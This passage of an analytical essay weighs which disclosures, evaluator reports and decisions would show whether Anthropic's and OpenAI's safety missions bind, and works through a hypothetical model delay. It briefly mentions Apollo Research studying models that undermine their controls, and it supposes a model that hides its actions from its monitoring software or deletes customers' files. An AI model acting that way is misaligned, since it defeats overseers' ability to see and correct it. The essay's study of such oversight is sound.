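A sale of stock by the OpenAI Foundation would be only a weak warning sign. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, which could be as little as 0.08% of OpenAI's value. Even if it sold half of its estimated 22% stake, it would keep control through Class N, and it would have less reason to want a high share price. Investors could then remove a director with about 75% of the other shares, down from 85%, but the foundation would still choose the replacement.

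A sale of some of the foundation's OpenAI shares would count slightly in the mission's favor if the directors wanted to make the foundation less dependent on OpenAI. It would count against the mission if they also sold the Class N shares or promised a buyer that they would vote a certain way. If the foundation sold shares in the listing, the prospectus would have to name it. After the listing, as an owner of more than 10%, the foundation would normally have to report sales within two business days.

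### What Anthropic will publish in 2027

Anthropic's first proxy statement should show whether the founders control the nominating committee, since Ortutay reported only that they were expected to. It should also disclose how often the board and its committees met, any business that directors and executives do with the company, and how the company sets executives' pay. If bonuses depended only on revenue, executives would have a reason to resist delays. Letting directors cut a bonus over a failed safety test would give executives some reason to accept a delay.

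The annual meeting will be less informative. The founders can decide who wins every seat the trustees don't fill, so a win for their candidates wouldn't show whether the mission binds. If a safety proposal reaches the ballot, outside investors' votes would be worth checking, though they would show investors' opinions rather than the trust's power.

Anthropic has already published its first public benefit report and promises a new one every year. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* groups the company's goals under five headings, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei mentions Claude's help with an Ebola outbreak and with finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. These benefits are real, but they came from people using the product, so they don't show that Anthropic gave up revenue for its mission.

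The report ends with a two-page commentary from the trust, which may become its most useful part. If the trustees used next year's commentary to name a decision they had questioned and describe what Anthropic then did, that would be better evidence that the mission binds than another list of good uses for Claude. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. The trustees could help ask those questions, since most of them made their careers elsewhere.

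The dates below are based on SEC and Nasdaq rules, the companies' plans and the announced length of two research projects at OpenAI, assuming that both projects began when the groups announced them.

| Date | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Around the end of December 2026 | Transluce finishes six weeks of work at OpenAI |
| Mid-March 2027 | Apollo Research finishes four months of work at OpenAI |
| By March 31, 2027 | Anthropic files its first annual report |
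| By April 30, 2027 | Anthropic discloses directors' roles, executives' pay and large shareholdings |
| First half of 2027 | OpenAI files publicly for its listing, if the current plan holds |
| Late October 2027 | The second year of OpenAI's duty to report on its mission ends |
| By mid-November 2027 | The OpenAI Foundation files its tax return for 2026 |
| By December 31, 2027 | Anthropic holds its first annual meeting, probably well before this deadline |

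### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Gadinis thinks Anthropic's weakest point is monitoring, because companies that discover a failure are often tempted to hide it. At Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX, insiders knew about the trouble long before outsiders did. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently let outside researchers into their offices, so a few outsiders may now learn about a safety problem early.

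Anthropic announced in October that it was giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR has six people at Anthropic with company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no stock in the company they assess and not depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

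Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) presented this as the main strength of the arrangement. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information, and it soon did so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

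Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is reasonable if the company is worried about a race, but it could also help Anthropic stay ahead. Readers at least know how much is missing, because METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not have settled the matter.

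OpenAI's program is narrower. Altman promised on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements set rules for the scope of their work, conversations with employees, disputes and publication. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

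AI safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he also praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. A short project by capable researchers can find important problems, but it may not overlap with the release that executives and testers disagree about.

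Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Within three weeks, it used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The public would otherwise have been likely to mistake an inconclusive report in March for a reassuring one.

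None of these groups has announced a role in board meetings. They might learn that a company released a model after testers had asked for a delay, but they are less likely to learn whether a trustee called a director the night before. Outsiders depend for that information on the people involved, on minutes disclosed in a lawsuit, or on state officials, who can demand OpenAI's records but have no similar role in supervising Anthropic's trust.

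If Anthropic is listed, an evaluator who knows that it is about to delay its best model has information that could move the share price. The evaluator cannot lawfully trade on it, and Anthropic will want it kept secret until the company tells all investors. Evaluators may therefore not publish their account of a dispute until months after the model's release. That account would still help readers judge whether the mission binds, but it would come too late to stop the release.

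### Events that would tell little

A company gives up almost nothing on the day it makes a new safety pledge. If a company whose mission binds has a 90% chance of announcing a pledge in a given year, and one whose mission doesn't bind has an 85% chance, then seeing a pledge should raise a 50% belief that the mission binds to about 51%. A pledge becomes informative when it comes due, as Altman's promise about evaluators did two months later.

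Outsiders can learn even less about safety from charitable gifts, though such gifts deserve praise for other reasons. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could give $10 billion to workers who lose their jobs, and the OpenAI Foundation could pay for a cure for a disease, without either company turning down a sale.

Delays that help sales are the easiest to mistake for evidence that the mission binds. Gadinis argues that Anthropic sells trust and predictability to banks, insurers and drugmakers. Delaying a release for a month to stop a model from deleting customers' files would make the model safer, but any good software company would do the same. A delay caused partly by a shortage of computing power would be equally weak evidence, even if the company cited only safety in announcing it.

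A new model that causes harm does not prove that the mission failed, because careful people can miss a danger. The evidence is much stronger if testers found the danger beforehand and executives released the model anyway to meet a revenue target.

### A model delayed for three months

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model on April 1, 2027. In early March, testers find that the model sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it. Anthropic postpones the release until July 1 and loses 10% of its revenue for the second quarter.

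If Anthropic would otherwise have taken in $17.0 billion, close to its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the delay costs it $1.7 billion in sales. Profit falls by a much larger proportion, because Anthropic has already committed to pay for most of its computing power. At an adjusted operating margin of 15%, it would have earned about $2.55 billion without the delay. With the delay, if none of its costs fell, it would earn $850 million, a third as much. An ordinary company's directors would certainly discuss a loss of that size, so the delay passes the test of costing real money.

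The quarterly report, due in mid-August, would be the first reliable document. Anthropic would have to explain a shortfall this large to investors, though it might refer only to "the timing of model releases". The third-quarter results in the autumn would show how much of the revenue was permanently lost. If a third of it came back because customers had only delayed buying, the permanent loss would be about $1.1 billion.

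Anthropic's risk report on the model should describe what the testers found. METR might be able to add when the testers found it and whether they asked for a delay, if Anthropic did not redact those details. The cost of the delay depends on whether Anthropic was short of computing power that spring. If it was already limiting customers' use of older models, it may have had little capacity to sell the new one, and the delay would have cost less than $1.7 billion.

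These documents could show why the model was late, but not necessarily who decided. Kevin Frazier, the law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus giving the board the final say on a release. The known rules on notifying trustees cover transfers of models and shares, and a release to customers may not count as a transfer. The trustees might therefore learn about the problem only if a director or employee told them.

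The order of events would best show who decided to delay the release. If testers report the problem on March 8, Dario Amodei postpones the release on March 9, and the board hears about it a week later, the founder made the decision, even if every trustee approves of it afterward. Executives might instead propose on March 10 to release the model on time with extra monitoring. If the board's safety and risk committee objects, and the four directors elected by the trust outvote the other three on March 18, the trust made the decision through those directors.

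Board minutes could confirm the second version. Delaware still lets shareholders inspect minutes and the material directors received, if they have a proper purpose and enough evidence to support it. The shareholder most likely to ask might be one who thought the delay had wasted $1.7 billion. That shareholder might have to promise confidentiality to get the minutes, and the public might see them only if a lawsuit followed.

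Without minutes, a reader can look for signs of what executives wanted. If they had told customers to expect the model in April, reserved computing power and booked advertising, they probably intended to release it until someone intervened. If the trust's next commentary then said that the trustees had requested an outside review in March, their influence would be plausible but not certain. A unanimous board vote would not settle the question, because directors often agree in private before they vote.

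The table gives rough probabilities of four results after testers raise a serious warning. It then shows how much two readers should revise their belief that Anthropic's mission binds, one starting at 50% and the other at 20%.

| What the evidence shows | Chance if the mission binds | Chance if it doesn't | 50% becomes | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives delayed the model themselves | 40% | 35% | 53% | 22% |
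| Trustees sought an outside review, and executives then agreed to a delay | 20% | 8% | 71% | 38% |
| The trust's directors overruled executives | 15% | 3% | 83% | 56% |
| Anthropic released the model on schedule | 25% | 54% | 32% | 10% |

A reader who knew only that Anthropic had delayed the model for safety, and not who decided, should combine the first three rows. Together they give a delay a 75% chance if the mission binds and a 46% chance if it doesn't, so a 50% belief that it binds should rise to 62%. If METR later reported that Amodei had agreed to the delay the day after the warning, the reader should lower that to 53%. His agreement would reflect well on him, but it would remove most of the reason to credit the trust.

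Competitors' decisions would also affect how much the delay shows. If Google held back a similar model that spring after finding the same problem, Anthropic's executives probably had commercial or legal reasons to wait too, and the delay should be treated as weaker evidence. If Google released its model in April and took Anthropic's customers, the delay would be more impressive, but it still wouldn't be evidence for the trust unless the trustees or their directors helped bring it about.
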